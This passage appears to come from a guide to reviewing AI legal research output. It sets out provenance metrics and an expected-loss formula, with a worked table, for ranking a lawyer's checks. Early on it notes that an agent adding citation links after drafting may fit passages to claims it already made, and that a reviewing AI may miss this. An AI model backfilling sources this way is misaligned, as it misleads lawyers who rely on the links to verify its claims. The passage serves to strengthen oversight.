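| Provenance coverage | How many of its important claims link to specific evidence? |
| Provenance soundness | Do the linked passages really support the claims? |
| Contradiction transparency | Does it show decisions that point the other way? |
| Audit effort | How much work does a lawyer need to do to check it? |

The agent should create these links while it writes. If it adds them afterwards, it may look for a passage that fits a sentence it has already written. A second AI agent that reviews the draft may not catch this. It often sees only the evidence the first agent collected, so it checks whether the report is consistent with itself.

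Links can't point to a decision the agent never found, though a record of failed searches can help the lawyer decide where to look next. A link can also falsely reassure a reader who treats it as proof without opening it.

### Dividing limited review time

When an office can't check everything, it should spend its time where a check prevents the most harm. Let $p$ be the calibrated confidence in a claim, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check catches the error in time, and $t$ the hours the check takes. The expected loss that the check prevents per hour is

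$$\frac{(1-p)\,d\,L}{t}.$$

Suppose a lawyer has six hours for review. A brief due in court cites 15 authorities, and at ten minutes each they take two and a half hours. The lawyer has to check these whatever the tool's confidence, so they come first. The remaining three and a half hours could go to any of these checks:

| Check | Confidence | Loss if wrong | Chance of catching an error | Hours | Loss prevented per hour |
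|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline in an injury claim | 98% | $250,000 | 95% | 0.5 | $9,500 |
| New search for law missing from the café memo | 70% | $40,000 | 60% | 2 | $3,600 |
| Authorities cited in the café memo | 97% | $40,000 | 90% | 1 | $1,080 |
| Main claim in a market report | 60% | $2,000 | 80% | 1 | $640 |
| Facts in a routine letter | 80% | $500 | 90% | 0.5 | $180 |

The lawyer should do the top three checks, which take exactly three and a half hours and prevent an expected loss of about $13,000. If she started with the lowest-confidence items instead, she would check the market report, the café search and the letter in the same time and prevent an expected loss of about $7,900. She would also leave the injury deadline unchecked because the tool's confidence in it was 98%.

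At $400 an hour for her time, checking the market report would be worth the cost on another day, but checking the letter would not. Until someone checks the report, the office should label it as unreviewed and show its 60% confidence.

Traceable sources change the ranking by reducing the checking time, $t$. If links to the relevant passages cut the time needed to check the café memo's authorities from an hour to 20 minutes, the loss prevented per hour triples to $3,240. The 40 minutes saved would be enough to check the market report if links shortened that check by a third.

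The ranking depends on accurate figures. If the tool is right about deadlines 90% of the time instead of 98%, checking them is worth five times as much as the table shows. The office can estimate catch rates by planting errors, and estimate the loss from the client's circumstances. It should also reserve some time to check answers chosen at random, including confident ones about minor matters. Otherwise it won't notice if the tool starts getting those wrong.
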